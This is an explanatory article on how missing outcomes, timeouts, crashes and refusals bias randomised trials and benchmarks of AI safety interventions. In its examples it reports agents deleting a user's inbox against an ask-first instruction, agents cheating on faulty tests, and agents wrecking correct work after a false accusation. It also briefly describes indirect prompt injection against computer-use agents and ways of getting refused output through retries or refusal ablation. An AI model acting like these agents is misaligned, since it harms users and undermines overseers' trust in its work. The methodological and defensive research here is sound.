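# Attrition and missing outcomes in randomised trials of AI safety interventions

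## Why random assignment does not protect against lost outcomes

In a randomised trial, the experimenter assigns units at random to groups called arms, applies an intervention in one arm, leaves the other as a control, and compares the outcomes. The design goes back to work by Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher in the 1920s. Researchers now use it to test measures meant to make AI systems, or the people who talk to them, safer.

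Comparing randomly assigned groups works as long as the experimenter learns the outcome of every unit. Often some outcomes are missing because an AI agent crashes or a volunteer closes the browser halfway through. Statisticians call this loss of outcomes after randomisation "attrition", and it can make a trial misleading even when the random assignment was done correctly.

### Two trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers trials that measure the causal effect of AI access or use, with people as the units. The units can also be agents, which are language models that operate software on their own. An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from start to stop.

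Suppose the intervention is an instruction to ask a person before doing anything irreversible. Fortune (2026) reported in February on a case that shows why someone might want such an instruction. Agents working for Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, deleted her entire inbox although she had told them to ask for confirmation first. To test the instruction, an experimenter collects tasks where the agent could do damage, such as tidying a cluttered disk or correcting a payment, and starts a couple of thousand episodes in a sealed-off test environment. For each episode, a random number generator decides whether the instruction goes into the agent's prompt. A grader then reads the logs and marks the episode harmful or harmless.

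One or two sentences in an agent's instructions can change its behaviour considerably. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that 7% of agents working alone cheated on programming problems that contained a faulty test, compared with 33% of agents in the first round of teamwork. A follow-up traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested safeguards more directly. They gave agents a piece of correct work, or had the agents produce it, and then falsely told them it had caused a fault. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged the work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before any deletion or reversal reduced this to 13.2%, and a software gate that blocked such actions until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed a second time reduced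 it to 11.9%.

Trials with people have much the same design. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) asked Americans for their view on a political question. They showed a randomly chosen share of them a short warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade, then had everyone talk to a chatbot instructed to change their mind. The outcome was how far each person's answer moved. Across two studies and 3,208 people, the warnings reduced this movement by about half.

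### Potential outcomes, and the outcomes nobody obtains

For any one episode, let Y(1) stand for the outcome if the agent receives the instruction and Y(0) for the outcome if it does not, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. These two values are the episode's potential outcomes. The effect on that episode is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 where the instruction prevents a harm, +1 where it brings one about and 0 where it makes no difference. Each episode runs in one arm only, so nobody ever sees both values. What a trial can recover is the average effect over all the episodes:

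E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E means "the average of". Now let D be 1 for an episode that chance puts in the intervention arm and 0 for one that it puts in the control arm. The draw does not depend on anything about the episode. Luck aside, then, each arm is a fair sample of the whole:

E[Y(1) | D = 1] = E[Y(1)]  and  E[Y(0) | D = 0] = E[Y(0)]

The vertical bar means "among units with". The harm rate in the intervention arm estimates E[Y(1)], the harm rate in the control arm estimates E[Y(0)], and the difference between the two rates estimates the average effect. Chance affects these estimates less in larger trials.

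The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) states that the difference in means is unbiased if assignment is random and there are no missing data. Let R be 1 for a unit whose outcome the experimenter obtains and 0 for a unit whose outcome is missing. Song (2026), in *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research*, points out that a trial with attrition has two gaps in its data. The experimenter observes only one of the two potential outcomes for a unit with R = 1, and neither for a unit with R = 0. For units with missing outcomes, the experimenter still knows the arm and any data recorded before assignment.

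The easiest thing to do with the R = 0 units is to drop them and compare the rest. That gives the complete-case estimate:

E[Y | D = 1, R = 1] − E[Y | D = 0, R = 1]

It looks like the earlier comparison with some rows deleted. The trouble is that R takes its value after the draw, so the intervention can change it. Write R(1) for whether the outcome would be obtained with the instruction and R(0) for whether it would be obtained without it. Both are features of the episode that exist before the draw, just like Y(1) and Y(0), and chance balances all four across the arms. That balance lets one rewrite the complete-case estimate as

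E[Y(1) | R(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | R(0) = 1]

The first average covers episodes that yield an outcome when the agent has the instruction, and the second covers episodes that yield an outcome when the agent does not have it. Random assignment does not ensure that these are the same kind of episode.

An instruction to ask before deleting could easily make the graded episodes in the two arms less comparable. An agent that stops to ask and waits for an answer uses up time. This makes no difference on short tasks, but on long ones the agent may hit its time limit before the grader has anything to grade. If long tasks also offer more chances to delete the wrong thing, the intervention arm loses some of its most dangerous episodes while the control arm keeps them. The harm rate among graded episodes would then be lower in the intervention arm even if the instruction had not changed a single decision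 to delete.

Some losses do not bias the estimate. If a power cut takes out a random tenth of the machines, the remaining episodes are still a fair sample of each arm, and the complete-case estimate is only less precise. More generally, Song notes that the difference in means stays unbiased when missingness is unrelated to the potential outcomes. The experimenter has to argue that this condition holds from knowledge of why outcomes went missing, because the missing values cannot be checked.

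### A trial with 2,000 episodes

A hypothetical trial of the ask-first instruction has 1,000 episodes in each arm. In the control arm, 900 episodes are gradeable, meaning the grader can score them, and 180 of those are harmful. In the intervention arm, 800 are gradeable and 120 of those are harmful.

| | Control arm | Intervention arm | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
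| Gradeable | 900 | 800 | |
| Missing | 100 | 200 | |
| Harmful, among gradeable | 180 (20%) | 120 (15%) | −5 |
| Harm rate if every missing episode counts as harmless | 18% | 12% | −6 |
| Harm rate if every missing episode counts as harmful | 28% | 32% | +4 |

The complete-case estimate of the instruction's effect is a fall of 5 percentage points, from 20% to 15%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.4 points to about 8.6, so the result is statistically significant by ordinary standards, and a paper could report it as a success.

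The last two rows of the table make that hard to defend. If all 300 missing episodes are counted as harmless, the rate of harm is 180 in 1,000 without the instruction and 120 in 1,000 with it, a slightly larger fall than before. If they are all counted as harmful, the rates are 280 and 320 in 1,000, and the instruction appears to increase harm. The 1,700 graded episodes are equally compatible with both results. Scoring the missing episodes as harmless in one arm and harmful in the other would widen the range further, to what statisticians call worst-case bounds.

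A bigger trial would not help. With ten times as many episodes and the same shares missing, the confidence interval would narrow to a fall of between 3.9 and 6.1 points, which looks very convincing, but the last two rows would not change. The interval accounts for chance variation among the gradeable episodes but not for the missing outcomes of the rest.

How much this matters depends on the size of the loss relative to the effect. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six language models under three prompts, one of which told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool. They ran every scenario under every prompt, so the prompts were balanced by design rather than by chance. Of 17,496 planned runs, they excluded 76 as errors and did a complete-case analysis of the rest. If all 76 had been under one prompt, they would have made up 1.3% of its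 5,832 runs. Depending on the model, the prompts changed the share of runs free of forbidden tool calls by 21 to 57 points, and a 1.3% loss could not reverse a difference that large. By contrast, the losses in the invented trial are 10% and 20%, and the effect is only 5 points.

### Attrition, non-compliance and selection

A unit can also depart from its assigned treatment without its outcome going missing. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) discusses attrition alongside imperfect compliance, in which a unit does not get, or does not do, what its arm prescribes. Yue's inbox is an example. By her account, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session to make room, and her instruction disappeared in the process. In a trial, an episode like that would belong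 to the intervention arm even though the agent acted without the instruction. The grader could easily score the result, so R would be 1.

Non-compliance can be total and still easy to overlook. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could receive messages from their teammates only by opening a chat. In a first pilot, none of the 36 Claude and GPT agents read the message, because the notice announcing it arrived after they had decided to submit their work. Comparing the arms at that point could not have measured the effect of reading a message. The experimenters changed the timing of the notice before the main run. Non-compliance of this sort dilutes the contrast between arms, but it does not unbalance them so long as the analyst keeps every unit in its randomly assigned arm, a practice known as intention-to-treat.

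Selection before randomisation limits the population to which a result applies but does not bias the comparison between arms, because the excluded units never enter the trial. In the second study by Orchinik and Rand, 60 people quit during the opening questions, before randomisation, and 135 failed to finish after it, so only the loss of the 135 can bias the comparison.

In agent experiments, it can be harder to tell selection from attrition. Mao and colleagues scored only runs in which the work had reached a verified correct state before the accusation arrived, and in about half of their tasks the agent had to produce that state itself. Discarding the unsuccessful runs is selection, and does not bias the comparison, if a safeguard is introduced only after the work is done. But if the safeguard is already in the prompt while the agent works, it could affect which runs reach the correct state,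 and the discarded runs are attrition. Mao and colleagues also excluded runs that failed for reasons on the model's side, which could likewise be attrition if a safeguard affected which runs failed.

All three problems occur in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with the one-day group as the control, and found that the longer break reduced loneliness. They had screened 7,900 people to arrive at 625 participants, who had to be willing, among other things, to give up AI for $40 a week. This selection affected both arms alike, but the results may not carry over to people who would have refused.

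After random assignment, the arms differed in both attrition and compliance. In the fourteen-day arm, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) completed the final survey of the intervention period, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the control arm. Among those who completed it, 81% of the fourteen-day arm and 92% of the control arm had kept to their assigned break. An analyst who kept only people who both finished and complied would retain 214 of 306 (70%) in the fourteen-day arm and 217 of 319 (68%) in the control arm. These percentages are similar only by coincidence. The fourteen-day arm would have lost 43 people to attrition and 49 to non-compliance, while the control arm would have lost 82 and 20. There is little reason to suppose that people who go back to ChatGPT in the second week resemble people who stop answering surveys.

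Kelly and colleagues ask experimenters to define "screened", "enrolled", "completed" and "analyzed". Separate counts for each stage, split by arm after random assignment, let readers see where units went. All 2,000 episodes entered the invented trial, every agent in the intervention arm had the instruction in its prompt throughout, and 300 outcomes are missing.

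## Agent episodes that time out or crash

An agent episode that stops early usually leaves a record, such as a log of the agent's actions, some changed files or even a finished piece of work. Whether its outcome is missing depends on what the trial measures and how much of this record the grader receives.

### How episodes stop early

An agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives a language model its tools, returns their results and controls when the episode ends. A timeout ends the episode after a fixed amount of clock time. A step limit ends it after a fixed number of actions, which may mean tool calls or model turns. A token limit caps the text the model produces (a token is a word or part of a word), either over the whole episode or in a single reply, which is then cut off partway through. An infrastructure crash is a failure in the systems around the agent, for example when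 the model provider's service stops responding or the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works, fails.

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used all of these limits. Agents in this benchmark must write the configuration that turns application code into a running, monitored service. Each of the 136 tasks allows 35 to 55 tool calls, 20 to 35 minutes, 16,000 tokens per turn and 200,000 per episode, and a separate switch caps spending at two or three dollars. The harness records which kind of limit ended each episode, which analysts need to know to tell slow agents from broken machines.

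Time limits are less reliable than step limits because the clock runs while the agent waits for the provider's servers. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times change with traffic, though the company has not measured the effect formally. If an experimenter ran the control arm overnight and the intervention arm in the afternoon, episodes in the intervention arm could time out more often for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Running episodes from both arms over the same period, in random order, avoids this.

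| How the episode ends | Was the task done by then? | Did the agent do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes | Observed | Observed |
| Timeout, step limit or token limit | Observed, if the grader accepts unfinished work | Partly observed: earlier harm is in the log, later harm is not |
| Crash during the episode | Lost, unless the files survive | Partly observed if the log survives, otherwise lost |
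| Crash before the agent starts | Lost | Lost |

### Harm before and after the stop

Let S be the time an episode stops and H the time the agent would first do something harmful if nothing stopped it, with H infinite if it never would. If H comes before S, the log contains the harm and the outcome is known. If H comes after S, the log contains no harm, and we can't tell from it whether the agent was one step away from causing harm or never would have.

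The outcome of a cut-off episode is therefore uncertain only if the agent had not yet done harm. If 200 of the 1,000 episodes in an arm hit their limit, and the logs record harm in 20 of them, an analyst who drops all 200 as errors discards 20 known harms. Only the other 180 have unknown outcomes. Statisticians call such episodes censored, and have methods for estimating what would have happened after the cut-off.

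An experimenter can also define the outcome as "harm within 40 steps", so that every episode that reaches the step limit has an observed outcome. This is a sensible estimand (the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate) if agents in real use will face the same limit, but it is less useful if users will let them run for hours. An intervention that slows agents down can reduce harm within 40 steps simply because the agents get less done.

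Stopping an agent early can create some harms as well as hide them, when the harm lies in the state the agent leaves behind. For example, an agent correcting a payment to a supplier might cancel the old transfer and then issue a new one. If the episode times out between the two actions, the grader finds the supplier unpaid, although the agent would have issued the new transfer a moment later.

### Work that a limit cuts short

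Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, and reports tests of 19 combinations of model and harness on it. At the standard time limits, more than half of all failed trials had timed out. On the same tasks and with the same time limits, timeouts made up 68% of failed trials under Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 18% under Google's, Gemini CLI. The two harnesses ran different models, so the harness alone may not explain the gap.

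The benchmark's tests run on whatever state the agent left, so a timed-out trial still gets a grade, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass. In those trials the agent had done the work but had not stopped. An analyst who marked every timeout as a failure without grading it would misclassify these passes.

To find out what the timed-out trials might have achieved, Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits for some of the agents, to as much as 32 times the original. Few timeouts remained, except among the small Qwen models. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex, OpenAI's harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own baseline harness. With more time that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5, so most of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed. Each agent's curve of solved tasks still levelled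 off below 100%, which suggests that some of the timed-out trials would have succeeded with more time and others would not.

The ask-first instruction also slows agents down, so an experimenter could rerun a sample of episodes from both arms with a much longer time limit to see whether the difference in harm persists when agents have time to finish.

Agents that hit a limit in the deployment benchmark had often finished the task. Of 952 valid episodes, 226 ended at a limit, all but one of them at the step limit. The grader rebuilt the service from the files each agent had left and tested it. The service met the whole specification in 123 of the 226 episodes (54%), compared with 516 of the 719 (72%) in which the agent submitted its work itself. Of the 103 limited episodes that failed, 38 had produced a service that built and started properly. Ding and colleagues do not say why so many were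 complete. One plausible reason is that agents keep checking their configuration after it is already right. The kind of limit also matters, since the files did not build in any of the six episodes where a reply hit the token limit.

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is at the opposite extreme. It tested agents on 146 problems in the analysis of spatial biology data, which record where in a tissue genes are active, and all 119 runs that reached the 100-step limit failed. This is partly because the grader reads only a final answer in a set format, so a run without one fails automatically, however good the analysis was. The agents were also struggling before they reached the limit. All 119 runs used Grok models, which averaged about seven formatting errors per problem and often got stuck retrying.

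Among episodes that hit a limit, 0% succeeded in one benchmark, about 12% in another and 54% in a third. These figures differ too much for an experimenter to apply any of them to a new trial, so the grader has to examine what the stopped agents left behind.

### What crashed runs would have done

A crash often leaves the grader with nothing to examine. The Terminal-Bench analysis of how trials ended kept only trials that passed, gave a wrong answer or timed out. It removed roughly 27% of the original trials as infrastructure errors, including provider interruptions, authentication errors, sandbox crashes and timeouts during setup. Removing them makes sense for a study of how models fail, but 27% is a large loss. If half of the remaining trials passed, the pass rate across all trials could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%.

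Some crashes do not bias a randomised comparison. If the setup fails before the agent starts, the failure cannot depend on anything the agent did. When both arms use the same setup, such failures remove a random share of episodes from each, and the experimenter can rerun those episodes. This does not hold if the intervention is software that the setup has to install, because that installation may fail.

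Mid-episode crashes are harder to dismiss, as an experiment Anthropic published in February 2026 shows. The company had noticed that infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of its Terminal-Bench tasks to fail. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each sandbox that amount but killed it as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a run. The company then ran the same model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no cap.

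| Setting | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (strict enforcement) | 5.8% | Baseline |
| 3x | 2.1% | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline (p < 0.01) |

Moving from 1x to 3x prevented 3.7% of runs from crashing. If these had been a random sample of all runs, they would have succeeded about as often as the rest, which at a success rate of 60%, for example, would have added 2.2 percentage points to the overall rate. Anthropic found no detectable increase. This alone is weak evidence that the crashed runs were not a random sample, because a change of two points is not much larger than the chance variation in such a benchmark. But Anthropic also reports that in most of the runs that crashed at 1x, the agent was exploring when it hit the memory limit and had never been on course for a correct solution.

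Above 3x, crashes fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, those runs would account for less than half of the increase. The rest must come from runs that would not have crashed at 3x but went better with more memory. Agents could now install large packages, start resource-intensive processes and run test suites that need a lot of memory. Removing every cap to avoid missing outcomes therefore also changes the conditions of the test. Anthropic recommends a ceiling somewhat above the guaranteed amount. In its data, a ceiling of 3x removed about two-thirds of the crashes without a measurable effect on success.

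Crashed runs are not a random sample, as one of the tasks shows. It asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents start by installing the usual Python data science packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish. Whether the run crashes depends on a choice the agent makes, and a safety intervention can influence such choices. For example, an instruction to run the full test suite before changing anything would use more memory and could cause more crashes in the intervention arm.

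Anthropic found that crashed runs would mostly have failed, but it measured success rather than harm, so those runs could still have been harmful. Harmful actions could also cause crashes. For example, an agent that deletes a system directory may crash its own sandbox, which destroys the evidence of the deletion. Sending the log to a separate machine while the agent works preserves the last recorded command.

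### A defence that uses up the episode

A safety measure can also lose episodes by making the agent's work harder. Some agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An attacker can plant instructions in an email or forum post that such an agent will come across, which is called indirect prompt injection. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) built a defence that hides every part of the screen that outsiders could have written from the agent's main model. A second model, which cannot take actions, reads the hidden parts. The main model can act on a value found there, such as a web address, only after a check against a trusted independent source.

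The defence was tested on 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a value the agent needs, for example with the address of an impostor who shares a colleague's name. With Qwen3.8-27B and no defence, the attack succeeded at least once in three runs on 43.6% of the tasks. With the defence, it never succeeded. The defended agent completed the user's task in 50.9% of runs, close to the undefended agent's 53.4%. In the other 49.1%, it achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's, compared with 17.9% without the defence. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model, 30.8% of the defended runs ended this way.

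Seip and colleagues examined why episodes protected by a defence fail. In some, the main model uses up its turns without declaring the task done or giving up, often because it cannot identify which hidden element it needs, and the episode scores zero. Others, typically long email tasks, reach the 50-step limit. In still others, the agent abstains because no check succeeds, which is closer to a refusal than a crash. The defence also reduced completion when there was no attack, from 90.9% to 50.5% on one set of 99 ordinary tasks.

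The evidence mostly suggests that early endings were not the only reason the attacks failed. The design gives a reason to expect no successful attacks, since the main model never sees the attacker's text and cannot use an unchecked value in an action that matters. A further test, with one run per task, removed the checks and the block on clicking in hidden areas. Attacks then succeeded in 3.8% of runs, while the share of runs that reached neither goal barely changed, from 47.4% to 48.7%. Early endings were therefore as common as before and did not prevent those attacks. However, the difference in attack success amounts to only three tasks.

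Attack rates alone don't show whether a defence lets the agent finish its task. The older defence CaMeL-CUA, which writes its whole plan before seeing the screen, also allowed no successful attacks, but 81.2% of its runs with Qwen reached neither the user's goal nor the attacker's. A program that closed every window at the first step would have the same attack rate as both defences. An ask-first instruction has no architecture that would explain a low harm rate, so a trial of one needs to report how many episodes in each arm hit a limit with no harm logged.

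### Counting a crash as a failure

Analysts must either score crashed episodes or leave them out. Workman and colleagues flag a crashed run as missing and then count it as a failure. They call this conservative because it penalises models that crash. They are right when the claim is about how much a model can do, because its score without the crashes could only have been the same or higher. If most crashed runs would have failed anyway, as in Anthropic's experiment, the rule also lowers the score only slightly.

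Counting crashed runs as failures is no longer conservative when comparing models. Suppose two models would each solve half of a set of problems if no runs crashed, but 2% of one model's runs and 12% of the other's crash at random. Their scores would be 49% and 44%, a five-point gap between equally able models. The rule is also not conservative when the ability being tested is dangerous. If evaluators want to show that a model cannot break into a computer system, scoring its crashed attempts as failures makes it look safer than the evidence warrants.

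Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, made agents' tools return errors, wrong values or nothing at all, and compared 450 such runs with matching runs without faults. The faults themselves caused some runs to fail, which complicated the comparison. Depending on the agent, 95% to 100% of the runs without faults finished, compared with 88% to 97% of the runs with faults. Runs that timed out or broke down under faults scored 0 out of 10, and the average task-completion score fell by 60%, from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them.

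Scoring the lost runs as zero favoured the claim that faults do damage. Iannillo and colleagues therefore also compared only the pairs in which both runs had finished, and found a drop of 57%. Leaving out the lost runs could bias this complete-case estimate, but too few were lost to matter much. The completion rates imply about 30 lost runs. If all of them had scored a perfect 10, the average under faults would have been about 3.9, still a drop of more than half.

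A grader that searches logs for harmful acts finds none in an episode that crashed early, so it records the episode as harmless unless programmed otherwise. This default can make a safety intervention look better than it is. Suppose an instruction has no effect on harm, so that 20% of episodes would be harmful in either arm if none crashed, and crashes occur at random in 10% of control episodes and 20% of intervention episodes. Counting crashes as harmless gives harm rates of 18% and 16%, so the instruction appears to reduce harm. With this scoring, a safeguard that crashed every episode would appear to prevent all harm. Counting crashes as harmful gives 28% and 36%, so the same instruction appears to increase harm.

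A cautious analyst scores the lost episodes against whatever the trial is meant to show:

| Claim | Cautious score for a crashed episode |
|---|---|
| The model can do a useful task | Failure |
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | Success |
| The intervention reduces harm | Harmful in the intervention arm, harmless in the control arm |
| The intervention does not make the agent less useful | Failure in the intervention arm, success in the control arm |

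A lost episode may need to be scored differently for different claims. When the protected computer-use agent ran out of turns, the episode counted as zero for both the user's task completion and the attacker's success. This made the defence look worse at preserving task completion but better at stopping attacks.

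## Refusals: an outcome, a missing value or an undefined one

When an agent refuses a task, the log is usually complete, with the request, any actions the agent took and the text of its refusal. The outcome can still be missing, depending on what the trial is designed to measure.

How a refusal is classified depends on what the trial measures. For example, an agent might decline a user's request to send the company payroll to a new bank account. If the trial measures whether the agent did harm, the refusal is an observed, safe outcome. If it measures whether the agent would have checked who owned the account before paying, the outcome is missing because the refusal prevents the trial from observing it. If it measures how accurately the agent made the payments, the outcome is undefined because there are no payments to check.

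### Refusals that count as safe outcomes

In a trial that tests whether an intervention prevents harm, an analyst can count refused requests as harmless, since refusing is one way to prevent harm. Every refused episode then has an outcome. This works well for agents that refuse at once, but less well for those that start the task and refuse later.

An agent can refuse late in a task and still do no harm. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes an agent that began a research outreach campaign. It looked up public information and saved notes, but refused once the task required a false identity and an email with a suspicious link. Its earlier steps were harmless, so "harmless" is a fair score for the episode.

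In a harder case, an agent is told to change the bank details of thirty suppliers. After changing twelve, it notices that all the new accounts belong to the person giving the instructions, and it refuses to continue. Although the episode ends in a refusal, the correct score is "harmful" because the agent has already diverted twelve suppliers' payments.

Graders that look for refusals in the agent's messages can get this wrong. AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks. Its refusal scorer, in the version used by *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), marks an episode as refused if any message in it is a refusal. An analyst who drops refused episodes, or scores them all as safe, would overlook the twelve diverted payments. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, also used AgentHarm and found that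 a small percentage of refusals came only after the agent had begun the task. They warn that a refusal rate does not separate these from immediate refusals. AgentHarm's harm score, which runs from 0 to 1 according to how much of the harmful task the agent completed, is a better guide to such episodes.

The measured benefit also depends on the scale used for harm. An intervention that makes the agent notice the fraud after twelve suppliers, when it would otherwise have changed all thirty, protects eighteen of them. A count of diverted payments shows this benefit, but a yes-or-no measure of harm does not, because the episode is harmful either way.

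An agent that asks a question instead of acting is also easy to misclassify. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) coded requests for clarification as refusals because the models did not do what the prompt required. In a trial of the ask-first instruction, the same coding would count the intended behaviour as refusal. Dropping refusals from the analysis would then remove the episodes in which the instruction worked.

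### Refusals that hide what the agent would have done

Evaluators sometimes want to know what a model can do, or how it behaves once it takes on a task. If a model refuses to write code for breaking into a server, they don't learn whether it could. The ability still matters, because someone may find a way around the refusal. When the trial is measuring ability, a refusal means the outcome is missing, much as it is when an agent runs out of time.

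What the model would have done had it not refused is well defined only if the evaluator specifies what removes the refusal. The simplest way to remove it is to ask again, as users do. *RAW* (2026) studied refusals by deployed chatbots and found that 58% of users' non-empty messages after a refusal retried or rephrased the request. Some users sent an empty message, and in a spot check the model frequently then produced what it had refused. A trial can allow for this by, for example, defining its outcome as harm within three attempts and making all three.

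Evaluators can also alter the model so that it stops refusing. The answer then comes from a different model from the one on trial, and the alteration may not work. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in each of five models and removed it. Three refused harmful requests less often afterwards, but the other two refused more often.

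Refusals can also have causes other than caution. Hadeliya and colleagues inserted up to 200,000 tokens of random text after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. They suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A confused agent may decline in the same words as a cautious one but would probably have acted differently had it gone ahead.

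### Refusals that leave nothing to judge

The problem of undefined outcomes is familiar to medical statisticians from trials in which patients die, and is usually called "truncation by death". *Causal Inference for All* (2026) notes that quality of life is arguably undefined, rather than missing, for people who have died. It gives a parallel from economics, where a job training programme can affect salaries only among people who have jobs.

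*Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes censoring, where an outcome exists but nobody recorded it, from truncation, where death leaves the outcome undefined. One trial can have both problems. Tong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian inference for cluster-randomized trials with multivariate outcomes*, distinguish patients who died from living patients who missed the final visit. An analyst can reasonably estimate the quality of life of someone who missed a visit, but doing the same for someone who died estimates the effect in a hypothetical world without deaths.

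Leaving out patients who died causes a different problem. If a drug keeps very ill patients alive, average quality of life among survivors can fall even though the drug made nobody's life worse.

Refusals can make a chatbot's accuracy look better or worse, depending on how they are counted. Suppose a trial tests an instruction that tells a medical chatbot to decline when it is unsure, with 1,000 questions in each arm. The control chatbot answers all of them, 700 correctly. The instructed chatbot declines 200 questions, of which it would otherwise have answered 60 correctly, and answers the other 800 exactly as before. Its accuracy is 80% if refusals are excluded and 64% if they are counted as incorrect, compared with 70% for the control.

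| | Control arm | Intervention arm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 800 |
| Correct answers | 700 | 640 |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 160 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 70% | 80% |

Accuracy rises by 10 points although no answer has improved. The instruction has prevented 140 wrong answers but also 60 correct ones, which may well be a good trade.

When a chatbot given the instruction declines a question, the quality of its answer is undefined rather than missing. The control arm shows how the chatbot handles such questions without the instruction, but this supplies only Y(0), the quality of the answer given there. With the instruction there is no answer, so Y(1) has no value, and neither does the effect Y(1) − Y(0). The effect on quality exists only for questions the chatbot would answer in either arm, which form the always-observed group. The alternative is to give refusals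 a fixed score. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) points out that in medical trials, a fixed score for death mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the outcome.

### Harm rates among accepted requests

Many evaluations report a conditional harm rate, meaning the share of harmful episodes among those the agent did not refuse. If refused requests involve no harm, it is related to the total harm rate as follows:

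total harm rate = share of requests accepted × harm rate among accepted requests

An intervention can move the two factors on the right in opposite directions. For example, suppose a trial has 1,000 improper requests in each arm, of which 600 are mild and 400 serious. Without the intervention, the agent accepts every request and does harm on 10% of the mild ones and 50% of the serious ones. The intervention is a filter that reacts to crude wording, which only the mild requests contain. It makes the agent refuse a random 400 of the mild requests and changes nothing else.

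| | Control arm | Intervention arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mild requests accepted | 600 | 200 |
| Harmful among them | 60 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Serious requests accepted | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful among them | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Total harm rate | 26% | 22% |
| Harm rate among accepted requests | 26% | 36.7% |

The filter prevents 40 harmful episodes and causes none, yet the harm rate among accepted requests rises by more than 10 percentage points. Serious requests make up 40% of accepted requests in the control arm and 67% in the intervention arm, so the two rates describe different sets of tasks. The total harm rate correctly falls, but it does not show that all the prevented harm was mild.

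Comparing the arms separately for mild and serious requests gives the correct result here because the filter refuses mild requests at random. In a real trial, an agent would probably refuse the more suspicious requests within each category, so the accepted requests would still differ between arms.

The same difficulty arises whenever analysts select episodes by something the intervention can change. Gupta and colleagues gave models harmful requests both in plain chat and with tools, such as one for making wire transfers. Of the requests a model refused in chat, they counted how many led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. For Qwen3-14B this share was 63% under a neutral system prompt and 39% under one with safety reminders. But the reminders were also in the prompt during the chat and may have changed which requests the model refused there, so the two percentages may cover different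 requests.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) acknowledge this limit in their own study, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They altered a model's internal activity to change how often it said it was being tested, then classified the answers in which it said so. Among these answers, the share that mentioned only a safety test fell from 43.9% to 19.4% when they pushed the model to make such remarks more often. They could not tell whether the model now described the same situations differently or made the remarks in a different set of answers.

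### How recent evaluations score refusals

Most recent evaluations compare models rather than randomised arms. They usually give every model the same tasks, so the full results are comparable, but they may not be once refusals are removed. Their scoring rules would have the same consequences in a trial.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 700 moments when a phone-operating agent's next action could do harm, for example by paying for a subscription without permission. It classifies each action as safe, unsafe or not useful. Refusing a harmful instruction counts as safe, and tapping an irrelevant part of the screen counts as not useful. The main results cover the 684 moments that software could score reliably.

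| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AutoGLM 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 62.0% | 19.0% |
| Unsafe action | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| No useful action | 27.6% | 71.5% |
| Safe, among safe and unsafe actions | 85.7% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM had a slightly lower unsafe rate than Gemini, but it did something relevant in only 28.5% of the moments, compared with 72.4% for Gemini. When it did, it chose the unsafe action a third of the time, compared with a seventh for Gemini. These conditional rates are not directly comparable either, because they cover such different shares of the moments. Reporting all three categories lets readers see both problems.

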